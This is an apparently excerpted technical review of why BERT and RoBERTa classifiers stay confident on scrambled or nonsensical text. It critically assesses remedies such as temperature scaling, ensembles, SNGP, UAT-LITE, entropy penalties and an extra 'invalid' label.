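| Transformation | Judged incomprehensible | RoBERTa kept its label | RoBERTa's mean confidence |
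|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 94% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reverse | 96% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffle | 94% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| CopySort | 95% | 90.5%* | 98.0% |
| Drop | 86% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Replace | 91% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| Repeat | 100% | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| CopyOne | 100% | 80.4%* | 94.9% |
| PBSMT | 80% | 57.0% | 95.1% |

*Share labelled "entailment", because the original hypothesis is gone.

RoBERTa's mean confidence on MNLI was 94.6% across all nine transformations, compared with 98.3% on the unaltered items. A model that gave the three labels equal probability would have a confidence of 33.3%. On the other four datasets, RoBERTa's mean confidence on the altered text ranged from 92.5% to 99.1%.

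### How much of the confidence is justified

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models "force meaning" onto text that has none. They argue that a reliable model would pick a label at random, with low confidence, because the transformations remove all information about the label. That assumption is doubtful for Sort, Reverse and Shuffle because they keep all the words, and a review that contains "terrible" and "boring" is probably negative whatever order its words are in.

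They fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples, then tested it on normal sentences. It classified 92% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 94% after ordinary training, and kept about 97% of its usual accuracy on MNLI. The words alone must therefore reveal the label in most of these examples, so a confidence of one third on shuffled MNLI examples would be too low for guessing the original label.

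People found this guessing much harder. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to try to reconstruct 450 altered MNLI items and then label them. The crowdworkers chose the correct label for 35%, compared with 77% for unaltered items. On film reviews, they got 49% of the altered items right, which is no better than chance. These figures combine all the transformations, so they don't show whether people did better when the words were only reordered. CopySort and CopyOne remove the original hypothesis, so nobody could recover its label except by luck.

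A fairer test of RoBERTa treats the label it gave before sorting as still correct afterwards. Even by this generous standard, RoBERTa was overconfident by 16 percentage points, since it kept its label for 79% of the sorted hypotheses but had a mean confidence of 95%. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the original labels were wrong. However, RoBERTa was also overconfident by 11 points on unaltered MNLI items, so part of the gap on sorted text is not due to the text being meaningless.

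The transformations that remove words provide stronger evidence of overconfidence, because they leave much less information about the original label. On average, RoBERTa kept its label for 78% of the hypotheses after Sort, Reverse or Shuffle, but for only 61% after Drop, Replace or Repeat. Its mean confidence was nearly the same for both groups, at 94.7% and 93.1%. Confidence exceeded agreement by 25 points for Drop, 32 for Replace and 41 for Repeat.

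These figures may understate the problem, since Drop, Replace and Repeat deliberately keep the tokens that influenced the model most. In some cases, they seem to leave little evidence. For example, Replace turned the review "old-form moviemaking at its best" into "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add", which RoBERTa still labelled positive with 99.98% confidence.

The results for copied text need a separate interpretation. After CopySort, the hypothesis contains exactly the same words as the premise. Someone trying to reorder them would probably reconstruct the premise, so "entailment" is a reasonable guess. The predictions after CopyOne are harder to defend. In one example from the Quora dataset, RoBERTa labelled "How do I post a question in quora?" and "ora" as paraphrases with 99.98% confidence. Here "not a paraphrase" was a suitable label, because a fragment of a word does not paraphrase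 a question.

The experiments support the conclusion that RoBERTa relies heavily on clues in individual words, and that its confidence doesn't fall much when the rest of the sentence stops making sense. They don't establish the broader claim that the models force meaning onto nonsense. RoBERTa does use word order to some extent, since sorting the words changed about a fifth of its MNLI labels.

More accurate encoders did not respond better. Averaged over the transformations, BERT-base kept its MNLI label 67% of the time, BERT-large 69%, RoBERTa-base 72% and RoBERTa-large 74%. BERT-base's mean confidence fell to 79% after Drop but was at least 89% for every other transformation. ESIM, an older, non-BERT network that processes words in sequence, kept its label 73% of the time. Because such different networks behaved alike, Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, where a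 few words are often enough to predict the label.

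## Why confidence stays high, and how far the remedies reach

RoBERTa's high confidence on scrambled text probably comes from relying on a few words that signal the label in its training data, but overconfidence has other causes. The usual training loss rewards extreme probabilities, the output layer doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is, and most classifiers have no label for inputs that don't fit any category. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

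### Training on single labels

Developers usually fine-tune a classifier on one label per sentence and minimise −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to that label. With two labels, let d be the logit of the given label minus the logit of the other one. Then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−d))

The loss is 0.127 at d = 2, 0.018 at d = 4 and 0.0003 at d = 8. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by making d larger. This continues even after the classifier gets every training example right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* linked overconfidence to this kind of overfitting.

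Single labels would do less harm if the same sentence appeared many times. Suppose "The film was unbelievable" appeared 100 times in the training data, 60 times as positive and 40 times as negative. If p is now the model's probability for "positive", the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. In practice the sentence appears once. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, enough to fit that one label without its probabilities reflecting that other readers would disagree.

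Label smoothing and training on label distributions both give the loss a minimum at a finite d. With a smoothed target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at d = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With a human label distribution of 0.6 and 0.4, it is lowest at d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Smoothing sets the same target for every sentence, and temperature scaling divides every d by the same number, so neither gives the classifier information about which sentences are ambiguous. Human label distributions contain that information, which explains why only they helped in Kohli's experiment.

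### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can also be confident because it relies on a clue that usually works. In ordinary NLI data, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often follows from it. HANS is a test set of 30,000 pairs in which this clue is useless. For example, every word of "The judge thanked the artist" appears in "The judge was thanked by the artist", but the first sentence doesn't follow from the second. HANS has two equally common labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would get 50% right. ANLI has the usual three labels, and people wrote its items to fool earlier NLI models.

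Hossain and colleagues tested BERT-base on both and on two less adversarial datasets, SNLI and IMDb film reviews. The table gives accuracy and coverage in per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Test set | Accuracy | Share with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on that share | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 48.1 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
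| ANLI | 31.1 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 42.1 | 34.1 |
| SNLI | 68.1 | 25.8 | 90.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| IMDb | 82.8 | 77.8 | 89.3 | 10.0 | 4.4 |

On HANS, BERT was right 48% of the time whether or not its confidence reached 0.9. On ANLI, its most confident answers were less accurate than the rest. Confidence did not help in deciding when to abstain on either dataset. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 0.529 on HANS and 0.713 on ANLI, slightly worse than the 0.519 and 0.689 expected from abstaining in a random order.

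A fitted temperature nearly removed the calibration error on SNLI but left most of it on HANS and ANLI. It can't help a developer find the wrong answers on those two datasets, because the classifier ranks them as high in confidence as the right ones. After scaling, only 6% of HANS predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 40% of those were right.

These tests are deliberately difficult. ANLI's items were selected because models got them wrong, which partly explains why confidence matches accuracy poorly on it. The figures show how badly confidence can fail when a shortcut stops working, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

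A model can also stay confident when nearly all of a question is removed. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) shortened questions one word at a time while leaving the passage intact. At each step they removed the word whose removal left the model most confident in its answer, and they stopped before the answer changed. In one example, they reduced "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" to "news". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

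With BERT-base, SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3. The most common result was an empty question (40%). People given the passages and the shortened questions gave exactly the right answer 32% of the time, compared with 82% for full questions and 17% for random fragments of the same length.

BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the procedure chooses each deletion to keep confidence high. Random deletions would give a better estimate of how confident BERT is on questions with missing words in general.

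Longpre and colleagues used the fragments to test three explanations. If the cause were a lack of pretraining, or the poor calibration that often goes with it, pretrained models should need much longer fragments. Their fragments were only slightly longer, averaging 2.3 tokens for BERT-base and 2.7 for XLNet-large, compared with 2.0 for DrQA, an older network without pretraining.

Across several question-answering datasets, fragments made with a model trained on one dataset also worked well on models trained on another, closing on average 47% of the gap in F1 between random fragments and full questions. This counts against the explanation that each dataset's own quirks are responsible, because the fragments should then have transferred badly. The third explanation was that relying on fragments makes models generalise poorly, but penalising confidence on fragments during training did not improve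 generalisation.

The researchers conclude that the fragments may contain useful signals that people can't interpret. This is plausible, but their tests don't rule out a shortcut that all the datasets share. In the versions they used, every question has an answer in its passage, so the model can often guess correctly from the passage alone by picking the span that looks most like an answer. That guess would be wrong when a user asks a question the passage doesn't answer.

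### Inputs far from the training data

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a different problem. A common type of neural network divides its input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers makes such a network's confidence in some label approach 1.

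The theorem doesn't apply directly to BERT. A sentence can't be scaled up like a numeric input, and a limited vocabulary and maximum length leave only a finite number of possible inputs. BERT also rescales its vectors in every layer, which keeps the logits bounded, and its layers aren't piecewise linear. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee high confidence on unfamiliar text, so testers have to measure it.

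Part of the reasoning still applies to the output layer. With two labels, the logit difference depends on which side of the decision boundary the classification vector is on and how far it is from that boundary, not on how far it is from the training examples. If a strange input produces a vector far from the boundary, the classifier will be confident even if the vector is also far from every training example.

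One remedy is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several copies of the classifier from different random starts and averages their probabilities. The copies should agree where the training data determine the answer but may disagree elsewhere, and disagreement lowers the average confidence. In the medical tests of MedBayes-Lite, Hossain and colleagues found that ensembles had the best AURC on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Their AURC ranged from 0.345 to 0.363 across four encoders, compared with 0.371 to 0.394 for single models. However, five copies needed 2.85 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.43.

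Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all the copies make. Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence that copies share shortcuts. When they trained the same model from different random starts, the resulting fragments were 57% similar (100% means identical words), compared with 14% for random fragments.

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, measures distance directly. It limits how much each layer can stretch or compress differences between inputs, so that unusual inputs stay far from the training examples inside the network. It also replaces the output layer with one that estimates a variance v, which grows with that distance. For two labels, a common approximation is

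confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−|d| / √(1 + πv/8))]

If d = 4, confidence is 0.98 when v is zero and 0.75 when v is 30. The square root works like a separate temperature for each input, so unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can change how two-label predictions rank by confidence. But SNGP is unlikely to help with "The film was unbelievable", because that sentence is close to thousands of ordinary film reviews.

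In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, SNGP had by far the lowest calibration errors, at 0.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 answerability, 2.1 on MNLI and 0.9 on SST-2. The SQuAD figure is suspiciously low, because on about 6,000 questions, chance alone would usually give even a perfectly calibrated classifier an error of about half a point or more. The results include no accuracy figure for SNGP. About half the questions have an answer, so a classifier that gave every question a confidence near 0.5 without reading it could also have a calibration error close to zero. The researchers warn that SNGP's figures depend on implementation details.

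Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest of these remedies to add, since it needs only repeated passes through the existing network. It reduced BERT's average ECE on the same three tasks from 10.7 points to 8.9. But the passes share one set of trained weights, so they are even more likely than the members of an ensemble to repeat the same mistake. On HANS, averaging the passes made the probabilities less extreme and cut the ECE from 30.9 to 25.1, but it did not help identify the errors, and the AURC rose slightly from 0.529 to 0.532.

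### Using dropout to change attention

UAT-LITE, the method that Hossain and colleagues propose, uses dropout inside the network as well as at the output. Attention is the step in which each token takes in information from the others. For tokens i and j, the network computes a score a_ij and applies a softmax to the scores, which gives the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. UAT-LITE first estimates how much token j's starting vector varies between dropout passes:

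U(x_j) = (1/n) Σ_k Std_m(z_jk)

Here z_jk is the k-th of the n numbers in the vector, and Std_m is its standard deviation over the passes. The method then multiplies the score before the softmax:

new score = a_ij × exp(−λ U(x_j))

The constant λ controls the strength of the change and is normally 0.5. The change is meant to give less weight to tokens for which the network's uncertainty is high.

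The formula doesn't always do this, because attention scores can be negative. Suppose a token with U = 0.5, and therefore a multiplier of 0.78, competes with one other token whose score stays at 2. If the uncertain token's score is also 2, the multiplier lowers it to 1.56, and the token's share of attention drops from 50% to 39%. If its score is −2, the multiplier raises it to −1.56, and the token's share grows from 1.8% to 2.8%.

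In several of the experiments, the default version instead applies the multiplier to the attending token i, so all of that token's scores shrink by the same factor. This is temperature scaling inside the attention step. It makes an uncertain token spread its attention more evenly, but doesn't single out uncertain tokens for less attention.

A more basic problem is that U measures the size of the numbers in a token's starting vector, not the token's ambiguity. Dropout with rate r sets each number to zero with probability r and divides the rest by 1 − r, so a number z ends up with a standard deviation of |z| √(r/(1 − r)). UAT-LITE uses a rate of 0.1 at this stage, which makes the standard deviation |z|/3. Apart from sampling noise, U is therefore one third of the average absolute value of the numbers in the vector.

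BERT computes that vector before using any information from neighbouring tokens. "Bank" in the same position gets the same U in "The bank closed" as in a sentence that makes its meaning obvious. The score therefore can't detect ambiguity that depends on context. This may help explain why UAT-LITE stayed 99% confident when Hossain and colleagues tested it on the ambiguous words "bank closed".

Hossain and colleagues got mixed results when they tested U. On MNLI, U had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the entropy of the output, but on SQuAD the correlation was −0.02. When they multiplied all the starting vectors by a constant, which doesn't change the text, the new ranking of tokens by U had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.23 with the old one.

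The table gives the calibration results, with ECE in percentage points. Dropout and UAT-LITE both used ten passes.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Plain dropout | 16.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| UAT-LITE | 16.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

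According to the abstract, UAT-LITE reduces ECE by about 20% on average. That matches an earlier version of the table, in which the average fell from 11.7 points to 9.4. In the revised table, it falls from 10.7 to 9.6, or about 10%, and ECE rises on SST-2. Plain dropout does better than UAT-LITE on all three tasks, and temperature scaling does far better than either.

The researchers argue that the improvement comes from the change to attention, not from dropout alone. Their evidence is a control that used UAT-LITE's dropout rates without changing the attention. Its average error was 11.6 points in the earlier results, hardly better than BERT's 11.7. This suggests that the attention step helps at those rates. But plain dropout on the same trained model has a lower error, so the control doesn't give developers a reason to use the attention step.

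UAT-LITE also did not improve selective prediction on MNLI, where the AURC rose from 0.1446 to 0.1483. It did not protect against spelling mistakes either. After random character swaps in 500 SST-2 sentences, the ECE was 13.3 points for BERT and 13.2 for UAT-LITE. Ten passes with UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as one ordinary pass, while temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

UAT-LITE's best result seems to come from HANS. On pairs whose correct label was non-entailment, accuracy rose from 25% to 38%, which the researchers describe as better behaviour when superficial matches mislead the model. But overall accuracy stayed at 48%. Since the pairs are split evenly between the two labels, accuracy on the entailment pairs must have fallen from about 71% to 59%. UAT-LITE answered "non-entailment" more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

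### Calibration and abstention on medical questions

MedBayes-Lite includes the attention idea as an option, but Hossain and colleagues switched it off in every experiment, leaving only dropout, temperature scaling and a confidence threshold.

The main benefit they report is a drop in harmful errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 in one of the more severe clinical categories. With PubMedBERT, a biomedical encoder, the rate of such errors on MedMCQA exam questions fell from 5.6% to 0.3%. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 1.2%.

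Most of this fall came from answering fewer questions. At a threshold of 0.7, the original system answered 54% of the questions with 57% accuracy, while the full system answered 10% with 82% accuracy. The two systems' risk-coverage curves were almost the same, so a developer could have reached a similar balance of accuracy and coverage by raising the threshold on the original system's confidence.

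The drawback is clearer in a harder test, where BioBERT, another biomedical encoder, was trained on MedMCQA and then answered questions from a different exam. The rate of harmful errors fell from 21.7% to zero, as it would if the system refused every question, but at the 0.7 threshold the system answered only about 0.2% of the 973 questions, or roughly two.

The researchers ran an ablation to measure how much each component improved calibration. PubMedBERT's ECE on MedMCQA started at 25.5 points. Temperature scaling alone cut it to 8.1, dropout alone to 9.2, and the two together to 3.0. Dropout also lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 45.5%.

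The system didn't help classifiers that were already well calibrated. Four encoders fine-tuned on PubMedQA started with an ECE of 6.0 to 7.5 points and ended with 7.1 to 7.8, and AURC got slightly worse for all four. The system also missed changes to numbers in the questions, such as doses or laboratory values, which matter in medicine. These changes altered 14% of the answers, but average confidence rose by 0.001.

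### Training a classifier to reject bad input

Adjusting a classifier's probabilities does not give it an output for invalid inputs. In their study of meaningless text, Gupta and colleagues first tried to solve the problem by improving calibration with label smoothing, temperature scaling and focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples that the model already gets right. RoBERTa's ECE on ordinary MNLI items fell from 0.11 to 0.06 with label smoothing, 0.09 with temperature scaling and 0.05 with focal loss.

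They conclude that temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss all failed to improve the response to nonsense, but their test can't support this for temperature scaling. They measured how often the model kept its original label after they scrambled the text, and temperature scaling couldn't have improved that because it never changes the label. Temperature scaling would have lowered confidence on the scrambled text, but also on normal text. The test is fairer for label smoothing and focal loss, and the share of unchanged labels fell by at most two points.

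The fitted temperature was 3.21, and temperature scaling raised the ECE on SST-2 from 0.05 to 0.24. The paper reports no other temperature, so the researchers may have used this value on all five datasets. If so, the SST-2 result shows that a temperature fitted on one task can worsen calibration on another.

Gupta and colleagues then compared three ways of rejecting nonsense. The simplest treats any input with confidence below a threshold as invalid. The second trains the model to be uncertain on nonsense before applying a threshold. The third adds "invalid" as an extra label. For the last two, the researchers made all nine kinds of nonsense from half of the training examples. The table shows, in per cent, each method's accuracy on normal text and the share of nonsense it rejected. Wrongly rejecting a normal sentence counts as an error.

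| Method | MNLI accuracy | MNLI nonsense rejected | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 nonsense rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 87.3 | – | 94.0 | – |
| Threshold only | 83.4 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 35.8 |
| Uncertainty training and threshold | 86.1 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Extra "invalid" label | 85.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 96.4 |

The extra label caught at least 95% of the nonsense on all five datasets and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This improvement was much larger than any calibration method achieved, but the test used the same nine kinds of nonsense as the training. When the researchers trained on one kind and tested on the others, the results varied widely. A model trained to reject sentences with their words sorted alphabetically caught 99% of shuffled sentences, which look very similar. It caught only 41% of sentences with half their words replaced and 29% of those with half their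 words deleted.

An "invalid" label also wouldn't solve the problem of ambiguity. "The film was unbelievable" is valid English, so a classifier would be wrong to reject it. Gupta and colleagues didn't test unusual but meaningful text either, such as language learners' writing. A model that has learned to associate odd word order with "invalid" might reject such writing.

The uncertainty training in the second method adds a term for entropy to the loss. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write it as

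total loss = loss on normal inputs − λH

Here H is the average entropy of the model's output on damaged inputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the entropy rewards uncertainty. The formula in Gupta and colleagues' paper adds it, which would reward certainty, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

Shinoda and colleagues applied the penalty to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SQuAD. They damaged the inputs in four ways: deleting the question, deleting all function words (such as "the" and "of"), shuffling the words in each sentence, and shuffling the sentences of the passage. The highest possible entropy, 11.9 nats, occurs when every start and end position in the passage is equally probable. On normal inputs, BERT's entropy was about 1.4 nats.

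The penalty worked well on the types of damage used in training. After training on deleted questions, BERT's entropy on such inputs rose from 7.0 to the maximum of 11.9, and its F1 score on normal questions stayed at 88. But its entropy on text without function words rose only from 3.4 to 3.7. The effect did transfer in some cases, as when training on deleted function words raised the entropy on shuffled words from 3.5 to 10.5.

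Training on all four kinds together produced nearly maximal entropy on each, except that BERT never learned to recognise shuffled sentences. The training did not make the models better at reading comprehension, which was tested on five other datasets and two sets of questions with misleading sentences added to the passage. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 62 to 25 on Natural Questions and from 31 to 14 on SearchQA.

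Much of the drop on Natural Questions seems to come from the penalty for shuffled sentences, which alone reduced the score to 18. Reordering a passage often leaves the answer intact in one sentence, and people who read the shuffled passages still scored 53, so maximum uncertainty is the wrong target for many of these inputs. RoBERTa may have learned to make uncertain predictions for any passage whose sentences were out of the usual order. The penalty for deleted questions is easier to justify, since people scored 0.1 without the question, and it did little harm.

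Longpre and colleagues found a smaller effect with a similar penalty on their question fragments. BERT's F1 fell by an average of 0.2 points on the dataset it had trained on and by 2.7 on other datasets. The penalty did make the model keep more of the question, and people could answer 44% of the longer fragments exactly, up from 32%.

Both studies found that the penalty reduces confidence on the damaged inputs it targets, which is what a developer worried about meaningless text would want. But training a model to give low confidence on nonsense did not improve its understanding of normal text.

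### A check for any remedy

A remedy for overconfidence on difficult inputs should lower confidence on them more than on clear ones. To test this, a developer needs difficult inputs, such as sentences on which readers disagree, and clear controls with similar length, topic and vocabulary. If the developer measures only the difficult inputs, any method that makes every output less extreme will appear to work.

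Comparing the fall in confidence on controls with the fall on problem inputs isn't quite enough either. Suppose a two-label classifier has a logit difference of 4 on every control and 3 on every problem input, which gives confidences of 0.98 and 0.95. A temperature of 2 reduces them to 0.88 and 0.82. Confidence falls by 0.10 on the controls and 0.13 on the problem inputs, so temperature scaling passes this test, although it adds no information about which inputs are difficult.

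The developer can correct for this by using temperature scaling as the baseline, with the temperature set so that the original classifier has the same average confidence on the controls as the remedy. The remedy passes if its confidence on the problem inputs is lower than the baseline's. In the example, the baseline gives 0.82 on the problem inputs, so a remedy that gave 0.88 on the controls and 0.60 on the problem inputs would pass easily. The AUROC for separating the two groups should also rise, and accuracy on the controls should stay about the same.

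The controls have to differ from the problem inputs only in the problem being tested. Hossain and colleagues added "It is not true that" to the start of 200 MNLI hypotheses and found that confidence fell by 8.3 points for BERT and 8.0 for UAT-LITE. They treat the fall as a sign that the models respond to a change in meaning. But a negated sentence is usually as clear as the original, and the extra words alone may have lowered confidence. Adding "It is true that" to the same hypotheses would show how much of the fall comes from the longer, more unusual wording.
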